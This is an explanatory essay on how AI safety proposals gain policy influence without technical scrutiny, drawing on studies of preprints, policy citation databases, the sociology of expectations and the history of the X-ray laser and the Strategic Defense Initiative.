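# How AI safety proposals gain policy influence without technical scrutiny

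## What it means for a proposal to reach policymakers unchecked

Governments get many of their ideas about making artificial intelligence (AI) safe or ethical from academics, companies, charities and campaigners. Only some of these ideas have had a technical check by the time a minister repeats them in a speech or a legislature writes them into a bill, and the speech or bill rarely shows which ones.

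Two cases show the difference between a proposal backed by evidence and one that reaches policymakers without it. In 2011, when the health department of New South Wales, Australia, was drawing up an obesity strategy, a University of Sydney research group first summarised the evidence for it. Newson, Rychetnik and colleagues (2018) traced that summary through the department's papers in *Does citation matter?*. They also found that the officials behind Go4Fun, a programme for overweight children, had adapted an existing evidence-based programme and cited the research on it. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a short statement urging world leaders to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, echoed its warning in a speech to the European Parliament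 that September, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) recount in *AI going rogue?*. Well-known scientists had signed the statement, but it came with no analysis and named no measure that anyone could have tested.

Whether anyone has checked an idea is a separate question from whether it is correct. The signatories may still be right about extinction, and a well-researched children's programme can fail.

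A *proposal* is a specific suggestion for making AI safer or more ethical, such as a technical method, a rule or an institution. The extinction statement is a borderline case because it calls only for priority, while a duty to test models before release clearly qualifies. *Technical scrutiny* is a documented check, by qualified people who did not write the proposal, of whether it would do what it promises. A signature does not count as scrutiny, even from an eminent expert, because people can sign a proposal without checking it. A study showing that a danger is real does not count either, because a rule can fail to reduce a real danger. *Policy influence* is a traceable effect on what officials say, cite, fund, sign or enact. Claims against regulation, such as a forecast that a testing duty would drive developers abroad, need the same scrutiny as claims for it, such as a forecast that the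 duty would prevent accidents.

### The route from publication to law

A proposal that goes the whole way passes through six stages.

1. **Publication.** The author puts the idea where others can read it.
2. **Attention.** Journalists, bloggers and other researchers pick it up.
3. **Intermediary.** A think tank, adviser or campaign group selects it from among many and puts it into terms an official can use.
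4. **Official.** A minister, legislator or civil servant adopts it in a speech, a briefing or a consultation.
5. **Text.** Somebody drafts it into a bill, a standard or a summit declaration.
6. **Law.** A legislature or agency makes it binding.

A journalist asks whether a proposal is newsworthy, an adviser asks whether it is useful this month, and a drafter asks whether a court could enforce it. None of them has to ask whether it would work, and each can reasonably assume that someone at an earlier stage did.

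Proposals also skip stages. In the United States, an agency that plans a new rule must generally publish a draft, invite written comments from anyone and consider them, so an author can submit a paper directly to a regulator without going through the press or a think tank. However, Love's analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), found that the binding text did not change in roughly two thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment. Love's explanation is that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record that will stand up in court.

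### Where AI safety ideas appear, and who checks them

Much of the writing on catastrophic risk from AI has never been published in a journal. It appears in blogs, books, company reports and preprints, which are research papers made public before peer review.

Preprint servers such as arXiv, the largest, screen submissions lightly and do not referee them. Researchers use them because journals are slow. *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (Suh, Bang and Han, 2025) reports that peer review can take from six months to two years. An AI finding may be stale by then. Companies also use preprints, and they publish reports on their own websites. A company's own employees usually write its reports on the systems it sells, and although some companies bring in outside testers, the company generally decides what to publish. University presses send book manuscripts to academic readers,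 while commercial publishers mostly rely on their editors.

Internet forums are harder to classify. On LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two sites where researchers post much AI safety work, people working on the same problem can respond with criticism within hours, and it stays attached to the post where anyone can read it. This criticism can be more thorough than a journal's. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky spent weeks on a shared blog arguing over how abruptly a self-improving AI could overtake everyone else, and few referees question an author for that long. Such criticism meets the definition of technical scrutiny when the critics are qualified and independent. But nobody has to provide it, and the author can ignore it. Commenters also often share the author's starting assumptions, and an official who receives the post as a printed summary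 doesn't see the comments.

In peer review, typically a few referees judge whether a paper's argument or method holds up, and the author must answer them. Referees seldom repeat an experiment, and they cannot test the rule that a policy paper proposes. They also miss errors. The review by Bareis and colleagues passed peer review even though it attributes the computer victory at the board game Go to "Aleph Alpha", a German company, instead of Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo.

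To measure how much AI policy has come to rely on preprints, Suh and colleagues searched Web of Science, an index of academic publications, for papers from 2015 to 2024 that contain the words "AI" and "policy", and counted those that cite at least one arXiv preprint.

| Share citing an arXiv preprint | 2015 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.8% | 50.4% | 37.8% |
| Europe | 4.8% | 40.9% | 38.4% |
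| South Korea | 0% | 44.9% | 42.2% |

The rise is large, but it starts from very few papers, with three of 108 in the United States in 2015 and none of nine in South Korea. The American share fell in 2024 because the total number of papers surged, while the number citing preprints still rose from 545 to 580. The study draws on one database and applies no statistical tests, and its text and tables don't always match. For Europe in 2024, the text gives 48.1%, but the counts in the table work out to 38.4%. The search terms are also a problem, because in machine learning a "policy" is also the rule by which a trained agent chooses its actions. The search has therefore probably included engineering papers, which routinely cite preprints.

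Above all, Suh and colleagues studied academic papers, and they state that they did not examine government documents. Yet when Tran and colleagues cite what appears to be this study, under the names Suh and Byrne, they change the finding's meaning by saying it shows that preprint citation in AI *policy documents* rose from 5% to 40%.

Tran's team collected 2,664 substantive public comments on 40 federal dockets (files of proposed rules or requests for information) concerning AI. Of the 4,451 citations to research articles in those comments, 41.9% were to papers that were still preprints when the comment was submitted. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and some of the rest may still do so. These figures cover the research people send to regulators, which may differ from the research regulators rely on. Still, it is fair to conclude that American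 officials routinely receive unreviewed research from every kind of sender.

### What peer review let through

Bareis and colleagues set out to test, roughly, whether the peer-reviewed literature on AI catastrophe is well supported, as it should be if journals are a dependable filter. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two indexes with entry standards, for work on existential or catastrophic risk from AI. They found 233 records, and 188 remained after they removed duplicates. They narrowed these to 110 by reading the abstracts, then to 81 by reading the full papers. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the 81 papers, using a shared coding sheet.

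Bareis and colleagues judged the papers bold and thinly supported. They report that many authors treat machine consciousness or superhuman ability as a matter of time without showing how it would come about, and leave "artificial general intelligence" undefined. Probabilities and dates are common. One paper in the sample puts the chance of human-level AI within a few years at 5%, and another argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Bareis and colleagues think such numbers make guesses look precise. Almost none of the papers discuss what an AI takeover would depend on in practice, such as chips, electricity, investment and politics. One exception is the work of the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that physical limits and falling research productivity stand in the way of runaway growth in machine intelligence. The review concludes that these futures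 are closer to "wishful worries" than to trajectories policymakers must prioritize.

The authors are critics of the existential-risk case and say openly that they want attention moved to present harms. Their method is interpretive, and they describe what "many" papers or "almost no" papers do without giving counts, so a reader cannot tell whether a fault appears in twenty papers or sixty. They searched only indexed work, which excluded the preprints and forum posts where much of the technical argument takes place, and they concede that critics also seem to publish elsewhere. The search is also more than two years old, and the field has moved very fast since. The study is weak evidence about whether the risk is real. It is more useful as evidence about journals, because it suggests that a paper on this subject can pass review with its main assumptions unexamined, and that an official who takes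 "peer-reviewed" to mean "checked" may be mistaken.

### How to tell whether a proposal had influence

The usual measure of whether research reaches policymakers is the policy citation, a reference to that research in a document from a government, international body or think tank. The largest collection of these citations is Overton, a database launched in 2019. Its software splits each document into paragraphs, scores them for signs of a reference (italics, authors' names, journal titles) and looks up likely matches in Crossref, a registry of scholarly works. According to its *How are scholarly references matched in policy documents?*, Overton aims for at least 98% accuracy and accepts that it will miss some references as a result.

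Most policy documents contain no scholarly references to trace. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined about 17.5 million documents in Overton and found scholarly references in only 7.7%. The share was 31.0% for think tanks, 20.9% for intergovernmental organisations and 4.7% for governments, and documents on law and politics were among those that cited research least. A think tank's report on a proposal is therefore more likely to cite research than the statute that follows it. *Science cited in policy documents* (Fang, Dudek and colleagues, 2024) found that policy documents had cited 3.9% of more than 18 million academic publications from the 2010s.

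Overton has a further gap for AI, because it cannot match a paper that Crossref does not list unless it holds the paper separately as a policy document. arXiv registers its papers with a different agency, DataCite, as the record of Murat and colleagues' preprint shows, and a count of Crossref's preprints in Leiden Madtrics' *Crossref as a source of open bibliographic metadata for preprints* leaves arXiv out. So Overton probably misses many citations of AI safety papers that exist only on arXiv, and no journal has reviewed these papers. Timing is also a difficulty. Szomszor and Adie (2022), in *Overton*, found that the research cited in policy documents is about ten years old on average. (Adie is Overton's founder.) Across 67,702 projects, they also found a moderate correlation of 0.42 between citation counts and the policy influence that British academics reported to their funders.

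Even a citation that the software catches may mean little. Newson and colleagues read 86 documents on childhood obesity from New South Wales and distinguished three uses of research. In instrumental use, officials apply a finding directly to a problem. In conceptual use, the research changes how they think. In symbolic use, they cite it to justify a decision they have already made. Newson's team found these uses very hard to distinguish from the documents alone, and could often say only that a study supported the argument in the text. *Quantifying the Relevance of Youth Research Cited in the US Policy Documents* (2025) summarises a study by Zardo and Collie, who examined policies on transport injury compensation in another Australian state and found that every reference served to support the policy.

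Research can also influence policy without being cited. Newson's team found officials quoting research findings without a source, or citing a review but not the studies inside it. Over a quarter of the documents were not public, and the team did not look for cabinet papers, which are confidential. Citation-matching software would also miss the one-sentence statement in von der Leyen's speech, because it has no journal reference. Tracing influence properly requires comparing wording, tracking funding and drafts, and asking the people involved. The Altmetric Attention Score, a weighted count of mentions in news, social media and similar sources, measures how much notice a paper attracted, not how much it influenced policy.

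### Who gains from unchecked claims

People who agree that policy outruns evidence disagree about who benefits. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, think that speculation about distant catastrophe is steering policy. They mainly object to a calculation in which even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by all the people who might ever live, outweighs any harm to people alive now. They say the 1% comes from polling experts about something that has never happened, but appeals to decision-makers because it looks like a measurement. They add that the resulting agenda suits AI companies because it leaves present business models alone. Their objection to the calculation is strong, but it applies equally to anyone who sets the chance near zero. The paper documents money and staff moving towards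 policy work, including a fellow whom the funder Open Philanthropy placed in a US senator's office, but it does not identify a rule that would have been different without them.

Tran and colleagues suspect that AI companies' calls for "evidence-based" policy may be a way of delaying rules, and they cite the tobacco and fossil fuel industries as precedents. In their data, comments from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as business comments of the same length. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of those citations were to preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities. This pattern is somewhat inconsistent with a demand that others produce proof, but it does not establish a motive, because a company that cites little may be stalling or may simply be describing its own product.

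## How expectations gain force before the evidence is in

A claim about a technology can attract money and legislation years before anyone knows whether it is true. Since the early 1990s, sociologists have studied how this happens, mostly in fields such as gene therapy, hydrogen cars and transplant surgery. They call this work the sociology of expectations, and by an *expectation* they mean a public statement about a technology's future that leads others to act. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) defines expectations as present representations of future technological situations and capabilities. Unlike a forecast of rain, an expectation can affect whether it comes true. A forecast that most cars will run on hydrogen, for example, may persuade a government to pay for filling stations, which gives carmakers a better reason to build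 the cars.

Van Lente's *Promising technology* (1993) supplied the field's central idea, that promises turn into requirements. People usually treat a statement about what a technology will do as a reason to start work, and soon as a reason others must join in, rather than as a description to check later. Van Lente found this happening at several connected levels, up to a whole culture's faith in technical progress, which he illustrated with the worldwide race to develop high-definition television.

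The usual example of an expectation that came true is Moore's law, the engineer Gordon Moore's 1965 observation that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. Chip firms planned for the next doubling because they expected their rivals to do the same, which is partly why the forecast held for decades. A warning can instead help prevent what it predicts. If a government acts on a forecast of disaster and no disaster follows, the forecast may have been wrong or the action may have worked. The sociology of expectations can explain why people took either forecast seriously, but it cannot show whether they were right to, because true and false claims can gain force by the same steps.

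### From promise to requirement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, thinks AI more capable than people would probably wipe out humanity. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes MIRI's proposal for an international "off switch", a standing ability to halt the development of the most advanced systems. In van Lente's cycle, the proposal would go through five steps.

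1. Someone announces a possibility. MIRI argues that governments could keep the power to stop dangerous AI if they prepared for it in advance.
2. Others accept the possibility and put it on an agenda. Funders and advisers ask how a switch might work, and a government with no plan for one has to explain why.
3. The promise becomes a list of requirements. Somebody must know where the specialised chips are, detect large training runs, hold the legal power to order a halt and persuade rival countries to accept one.
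4. The requirements justify a protected space, meaning money, staff and time for people who do not yet have to show that the idea works. A ministry might, for instance, fund research on chips that report their location.
5. The work yields results, and the results become new promises. A working prototype of such a chip counts as progress towards the off switch, while a failed one becomes an argument for a bigger budget.

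MIRI has taken the first step, and the other four are a projection from the theory.

Van Lente and Arie Rip (1998), in *Expectations in Technological Developments*, explain why the second step is hard to resist. An expectation includes roles for people who never agreed to them. Once enough others share the expectation, those people must either take up their roles or justify staying out. The off-switch proposal includes roles for chipmakers, AI companies and the governments of the United States and China, and any of them that ignores it can look reckless.

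Technical scrutiny tends to drop out of the cycle at step 3. Before then, people can still ask whether an off switch would stop a government that was determined to cheat. Afterwards, that question is one task among many in a work programme, and the programme's existence suggests that somebody has already answered it. A new idea often needs a protected space before anyone can test it, so the space is not a fault in itself. *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) notes that repeated rounds may narrow the gap between what people promised and what they can do, but not always. The danger for policy is that a legislature can turn the list from step 3 into law before step 5 has produced any results.

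Vagueness helps a promise gain influence, at least at first. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games* examines nanotechnology's broad, open-ended promise in two fields, large-area electronics and drug delivery. That breadth made the promise powerful in policy discussion, but firms held back from investing because nobody had specified what customers would want. "Trustworthy AI" is similarly broad, and officials can endorse it without choosing a test that an AI system could fail. A detailed scenario can also attract attention, as the month-by-month *AI 2027* did in 2025.

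### Who doubts and who believes

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that the most confident people were those committed to the missile programme who used the engineers' figures without having produced them. The engineers who built and tested the guidance systems were less certain because they knew how much could go wrong. People who were alienated from the programme, or who favoured a rival weapon such as the bomber, were also more doubtful. Uncertainty plotted against distance from the work is therefore high at both ends and low in the middle, a dip MacKenzie called the *certainty trough*.

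Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, applied the idea to xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and tissues into people. In the early 1990s researchers hoped that organs from genetically altered pigs would get past the human immune system, and one British company expected clinical trials in 1996. Researchers then found further immune barriers. About a decade after the excitement began, Brown and Michael interviewed researchers, surgeons, a regulator and patients' representatives, and asked them what they remembered expecting.

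Almost everyone told the same story of early promise and later disappointment, but they disagreed about whether it would repeat itself with stem cells. A researcher at the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh, where much of the interest in cloning began, predicted that stem cells would meet the same obstacles. A kidney surgeon who had worked on the immunology of animal transplants, and had watched the hopes for them fail, expected stem cells to advance quickly because they went less against nature. So distance has to be measured separately for each technology. Someone can be sceptical about one field and still be in the certainty trough for a neighbouring one, and this may be true of an eminent scientist who vouches for a proposal outside their own specialism.

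MacKenzie's pattern has an obvious exception, since the scientists closest to a technology are often its loudest promoters. Brown and Michael reply that these scientists have doubts as researchers, but when they seek investment as entrepreneurs, they become users of their own findings and share other users' confidence. This is plausible, but it makes the pattern very hard to refute, because any confident scientist can be reclassified as a user.

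There is some evidence that officials belong in the trough. The regulator whom Brown and Michael interviewed recalled that whole-organ transplants "did seem to be just round the corner". The regulator's committee had a transplant surgeon but no neurologists, because its founders were thinking of whole organs, although animal cells might also have been used to treat the brain. The founders' early expectation therefore shaped which experts were on the committee to question it. Officials also create expectations. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev's summary of a 2022 study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive.

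One regulator's memory is weak evidence, though, and governments write strategies to persuade. The confident people MacKenzie describes were committed to a programme as well as distant from the laboratory. A civil servant comparing five proposals is just as distant as a minister who has announced one of them, but has nothing to defend yet. Officials probably enter MacKenzie's certainty trough when they adopt a proposal, because a negative finding would then start to embarrass them.

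### Promoters and selectors

Before officials adopt an option, they face people who each want a different one to win. *Technology assessment* (Garud and Ahlstrom, 1997) examines this relationship in health care and finds that insiders, who develop a technology, assess it differently from outsiders, who have to choose among the options. Insiders ask how to make the device work and treat each fault as the next problem to solve, while outsiders want to know how it compares with the alternatives. That comparison needs a common test, which insiders may have little reason to provide. In 1973, participants at an international conference were already asking for organised comparative testing of cochlear implants, electronic devices that give deaf people a sense of sound.

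Sjoerd Bakker, van Lente and Marius Meeus, in *Arenas of expectations for hydrogen technologies*, call the promoters *enactors* and those who choose *selectors*. They followed the attempt to store hydrogen in cars using metal hydrides, solids that absorb the gas. The working-paper version describes hydrides as still underdeveloped compared with tanks of compressed or liquid hydrogen, and argues that technological communities secure their place on research agendas by feeding and maintaining expectations. Bakker (2011), in *Competing expectations*, found that developers tried to spread high expectations of their own options and low expectations of their competitors'.

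When no technology is ready, people choosing between the options must decide whose claims to believe. In *Credible expectations* (2012), Bakker, van Lente and Meeus examined the US Department of Energy's hydrogen programme and found that a credible expectation rests on three arguments. Promoters point to what the technology can do now and how fast it has improved, describe a path to better performance, and name a goal that society needs to reach. Rivals can dispute each argument, and they usually claim to serve the same goal, so the goal does little to help people choose between them.

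Judged this way, many AI safety proposals are lopsided. The off switch has an enormous goal, a partly sketched path and no record of performance. The forecast that a testing duty would drive AI developers abroad also has a weighty goal, protecting a national industry. Anyone who makes that forecast should show officials what developers did when other places passed similar duties. A selector who asked each side for its record first would quickly see how much of each case rests on the goal alone.

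But selectors have a stake in what they judge. The Department of Energy chose among hydrogen technologies while also promoting hydrogen, and it needed promising components to keep its plan believable. When critics challenged the plan, its managers dropped the weaker components. Bakker found that selectors generally narrow their choices when expectations are low, partly to save money and partly because a long list of options suggests that none of them is convincing. A government that has announced an AI safety programme may have the same reason to cut an unproven method or to keep praising one, and neither decision would show how well the method works.

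The consequences of being wrong also fall unevenly. Brown and Michael point out that biotechnology entrepreneurs gain immediately from a rising share price, while investors, patients and policymakers bear most of the harm from later failures. A policy proposal has no share price, but its author can gain attention, grants and invitations on the day a minister adopts it, and will seldom have to account for it five years later.

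### When the expectation is a warning

Most of this research concerns hopes, but the theory also covers fears. Borup and Konrad count threats and risks as "negative" expectations, and think that most fields have more hopes than fears. Selin (2006) describes nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, as full of both. Fear does not always prevail, and Brown and Michael cite Michael Mulkay's study of parliamentary debates on embryo research, in which appeals to hope proved almost unassailable. But a warning can pass through the same cycle as a promise, because if a danger is possible, somebody must prepare for it, and that requires a budget, an office and a law.

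In *If and Then* (2007), an essay on the ethics of nanotechnology, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to sentences that begin with a possible development and end with a duty to respond now. An example might be "If brain implants ever let people control machines by thought, then society must decide today who will have access to them." The speaker starts with a guess and then, without offering evidence, treats it as a fact that demands a decision. Nordmann thought this wasted ethical attention, which is scarce and needed for technologies already in use.

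Rebecca Roache answered him in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008). She argued that attention should go where it will do the most good, and that an unlikely development with very large consequences can deserve more attention than a likely one with small consequences. Precaution requires this kind of reasoning in any case, because supporters of a rule meant to prevent an accident must argue from something that has not happened.

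The disagreement narrows once the "then" is a specific policy. A modest chance of serious harm is reason enough to fund research or require companies to report their test results, since both cost little and a government can reverse them. A worldwide halt would cost a great deal, so its supporters need correspondingly better evidence for the "if" and for each step between the "if" and the harm. Nordmann's objection also doesn't apply to some of the arguments it seems to target. For example, the calculation that Loi and colleagues criticise multiplies a 1% chance of extinction by the number of all future lives, which doesn't treat extinction as a fact because the 1% remains part of the calculation.

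The historian of technology Lee Vinsel made a different complaint in *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021). He argued that some critics repeat a company's inflated claims about its product as warnings. If a company boasts that its software can steer what people want, these critics warn of the danger, though neither side has checked whether the software can do it. Vinsel called this "criti-hype" and noted that critics benefit from it too, since a terrifying technology makes its critics important.

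A good test of a warning is whether the critic has evidence about the technology beyond the promoter's word. But a warning that fails this test may still be correct. In early 2021, a warning based on company claims that language models would soon write working software could have looked like criti-hype. Within a year, programmers were using such models at work.

### Competing stories about AI

Several recent studies apply these ideas to the public argument about AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three manifestos: MIRI's statement of the extinction problem, the investor Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a group concerned with present harms to marginalised communities. They conclude that each camp treats the future as more or less settled, which narrows the range of policies that seem possible. People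 who fear extinction press for central control, Andreessen's camp rejects regulation, and some critical scholars come to see reform as futile.

The study relies on one text per camp, and its own descriptions fit poorly with its conclusion. MIRI would have no use for an off switch if it thought the outcome was inevitable, and DAIR insists that people can refuse harmful systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev also credit critical scholars with helping to shape the European Union's AI Act, so those scholars do not seem to have given up on governance. The study refers to the narratives' "potential" to enter policymaking but does not trace any particular law to them.

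Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, used a wider sample of 31 texts, most of them from the year after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They classed 13 as the work of enthusiasts, ten as the work of "catastrophists" and five as critical; the other three presented several views. They compared the claims with technical research and then asked what politics each claim implied. In one of their examples, Bill Gates says what AI will be able to do *once* developers can generalise a learning algorithm. Gates, an optimist, thereby assumes that they will, which is the kind of assumption Nordmann complained of. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues argue that such language leaves voters less to decide, because it presents a choice as only a matter of time. They chose prominent texts written largely for general readers, so their findings apply to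 the public debate and may not hold for the technical papers behind it.

Morris (2026), in *VET*, sorts American media coverage by whether it likes AI, how capable it thinks AI is and how fast it expects change. She calls the four resulting stories Hype, Doom, Denial and Normalcy, and argues that each exaggerates something. Treating denial as a story with its own errors is useful, since officials often take scepticism for the cautious default. Morris also suggests that some people who signed the 2023 extinction statement may have meant only that the risk was above zero, and that headlines made extinction sound close. Her treatment of Doom is less satisfactory. She says it leads the public to overestimate "extremely low-probability events", but whether the probability is that low is the point in dispute, and sorting opinions cannot settle it.

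### The hype cycle

Officials are most likely to know these ideas from the hype cycle, a curve that the American consultancy Gartner has published since 1995. On the curve, expectations of a new technology climb to a "peak of inflated expectations", drop into a "trough of disillusionment" and then rise gently to a "plateau of productivity". Gartner places dozens of technologies on the curve each year, and its clients use it to time their investments.

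In *Scrutinizing Gartner's Hype Cycle Approach* (2010), Martin Steinert and Larry Leifer looked for the theory behind the hype cycle and found that its curve merges two others, one for public enthusiasm and one for technical maturity. These measure different things, and they won't necessarily combine into the same shape every time. In *The hype cycle model* (2016), Ozgur Dedehayir and Steinert searched Gartner's records for technologies that had followed the curve and found inconsistencies. They thought the idea of hype was worth keeping, but not necessarily the cycle. In *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013), Van Lente, Spitters and Peine found that the pattern differed among internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors.

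Hydrogen does not fit a single curve either. *The role of overpromising in system change* describes two periods of enthusiasm for a hydrogen economy, in the 1970s and around 2000, each with its own social dynamics. Bakker blamed the low expectations of hydrogen cars in 2011 largely on earlier overpromising by their supporters. A technology can also fail and never reach a plateau.

Brown and Michael had already found that any such hype curve relies on circular reasoning. Observers decide that a technology is at an early stage because people are excited about it, then dismiss the excitement because the technology is at an early stage. An official who puts AI safety "at the peak of the hype cycle" is reasoning the same way, and still has to find out whether the proposal under consideration would work.

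## Earlier technologies: the X-ray laser, cold fusion, nanotechnology and recombinant DNA

Governments acted on unchecked claims about new technologies long before they had AI policies. In the early 1980s, a famous physicist told the White House that a laser powered by a nuclear bomb could help stop a Soviet missile attack. In 1989, two chemists announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar. Proponents of nanotechnology promised tiny machines that could build almost anything, and warned that the machines might consume the living world. In the 1970s, by contrast, molecular biologists paused some of their own experiments until they had discussed the dangers.

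The same questions apply to each case: who vouched for the claim, what officials did before a review, which review followed and how soon, and whether the claim was right. The X-ray laser and cold fusion are famous largely because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often officials act too early. But the letters, hearings and audits from these two cases show in detail how people avoided, delayed or carried out a review.

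### The X-ray laser

Edward Teller, who helped develop the hydrogen bomb, was a former director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California. He encouraged younger physicists there who were working on Excalibur, a nuclear bomb surrounded by thin rods. The explosion would flood the rods with X-rays, and each rod, just before vaporising, would send a narrow X-ray beam towards a missile perhaps thousands of kilometres away. If one bomb could destroy dozens of missiles, defence might become cheaper than attack.

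Teller had unusual access to President Ronald Reagan. *A Shield in Space?* (Lakoff and York, 1989) describes a White House meeting in January 1982 at which Teller and several wealthy supporters of the president urged a missile defence programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Teller met Reagan again that September. The president's science adviser, George Keyworth, had invited Teller to argue for basic research, but Teller lobbied for the X-ray laser instead, and reportedly said that Livermore had made a breakthrough and that the Soviets were making progress too. On 23 March 1983 Reagan announced on television a research effort to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". It became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars.

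How much Teller contributed to that decision is uncertain. Reagan had wanted a missile defence since at least 1979, when he visited the command centre that tracks incoming missiles and learned that it could not stop one. Lakoff and York think the programme reflected Reagan's own outlook more than anything else.

The evidence is clearer that the government already had technical advice and bypassed it. High Frontier, a campaign group led by a retired general, had proposed space-based interceptors at a cost of about $24 billion. The Defense Department's advanced research agency examined the plan, and the agency's director told Congress to expect $200 billion to $300 billion for acquisition alone. A White House Science Council panel had reviewed new technologies, including the X-ray laser, and found none likely to have a revolutionary effect soon. Victor Reis, a physicist on Keyworth's staff,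 had reported that such a defence would be much easier to counter than to build. When Reis saw a draft of the speech, he compared the idea to Laetrile, a quack cancer cure.

Reagan's aide Martin Anderson later wrote that the normal course would have been to ask the Defense Department to study the idea, but nobody suggested it because they all knew it wouldn't work. Keyworth learned of the decision five days before the speech, and the Pentagon's senior technologist learned of it about nine hours before. Reagan ordered two studies of the idea's feasibility and likely impact only after the speech. John Bardeen, who had won two Nobel prizes in physics, resigned from the Science Council over the lack of review.

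Lakoff and York openly oppose SDI, and York had run the Pentagon's research under two earlier presidents, so he had reasons to prefer the usual channels. Administration officials replied that eminent scientists had wrongly dismissed new technologies before. That is true, and it is a reason to examine the experts' arguments, but it doesn't help in deciding whether a particular laser will work.

### Woodruff's unsent letters

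In December 1983 Teller wrote to Keyworth that the X-ray laser was ready for engineering and that three measurements from a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions. Roy Woodruff, the Livermore manager responsible for the laser, drafted a correction to say that the agreement was qualitative, that many physics questions were open and that nobody had established a military use. The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that he not send it, and he didn't.

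A year later Teller wrote to the arms negotiator Paul Nitze and to the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, about a much brighter version called Super-Excalibur. He told Nitze that one device the size of an executive desk could potentially destroy every Soviet land-based missile that came into its view. Nobody had tested the concept in a nuclear explosion. Woodruff drafted another letter, in which he called such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely", and Batzel again preferred that the letter stay in the laboratory. Woodruff briefed Nitze in person for about two hours but left nothing in writing, and he never got to make his case to McFarlane.

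These details come from *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. Woodruff resigned his post in October 1985 and filed a grievance in April 1987. The grievance became public that October, when the Los Angeles Times, in *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987), quoted his complaint that Teller and a colleague, Lowell Wood, had given top policymakers "overly optimistic, technically incorrect" information. The University of California, which ran Livermore, called the dispute a valid difference of opinion.

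GAO's findings do not fully support either side. About two weeks after drafting his first unsent letter, Woodruff circulated a memorandum to Keyworth and others that described two of the three measurements as in excellent quantitative agreement with predictions. Livermore's official briefings also made many claims similar to Teller's. But Woodruff also wrote in the memorandum that more experiments were needed before anyone could judge the laser's potential as a weapon, and his eventual successor told GAO that the laser had not been ready for engineering in 1983 and still wasn't in 1988.

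GAO's auditors compared Teller's and Wood's statements about the laser with the laboratory's official ones, which they took as the standard. They did not try to determine whether either set was correct, so the inquiry was not technical scrutiny. If Livermore as a whole was too optimistic, this method would have made Teller's statements look normal. There is some sign that it was, because part of Wood's 1985 briefing to the director of the CIA rested on nuclear test results that the laboratory itself later found to be wrong. The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989) reports that a California congressman asked GAO to retract its "misleading, and biased" investigation, and that GAO declined.

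Senior officials told a Department of Energy investigator that they had not felt misled, because advocates of visionary technologies always talked that way. They may have discounted Teller's claims, but those claims reached them in writing, while any corrections were mostly spoken. Anyone who later consulted Nitze's files would have found Teller's claim about a desk-sized weapon and no objection to it.

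### What the physicists found

The American Physical Society (APS), the main professional body for American physicists, authorised its own study of beam weapons in November 1983. Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons* describes the delays that followed. The society hoped to publish by autumn 1985, but the study group first met only in February of that year. Because the group had access to secret material, the SDI office had to clear its text. The group submitted what it considered an unclassified report in September 1986, and in December the office replied that roughly half of it was classified. After paragraph-by-paragraph negotiation, the society released more than 800 typed pages on 23 April 1987, four years and one month after Reagan's speech.

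In *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*, Bloembergen, Patel, Avizonis and colleagues from universities, companies and the weapons laboratories estimated that the power and beam quality of every candidate beam weapon had to improve at least a hundredfold before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defence. Excimer lasers, which use short-lived molecules in a gas, needed about ten thousand times more energy per pulse. The group thought it would take a decade or more of intensive research just to learn whether such weapons could be effective and survive an attack.

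The study accepted that a nuclear explosion had powered an X-ray laser, but said that nobody had shown the laser could be militarily useful and that many of its physical concepts still needed validation. The study's terms excluded any evaluation of the nuclear explosion that would power the laser, because that subject was secret. As a result, the most thorough public review of beam weapons could say less about the X-ray laser, which Teller had promoted, than about the other weapons it covered.

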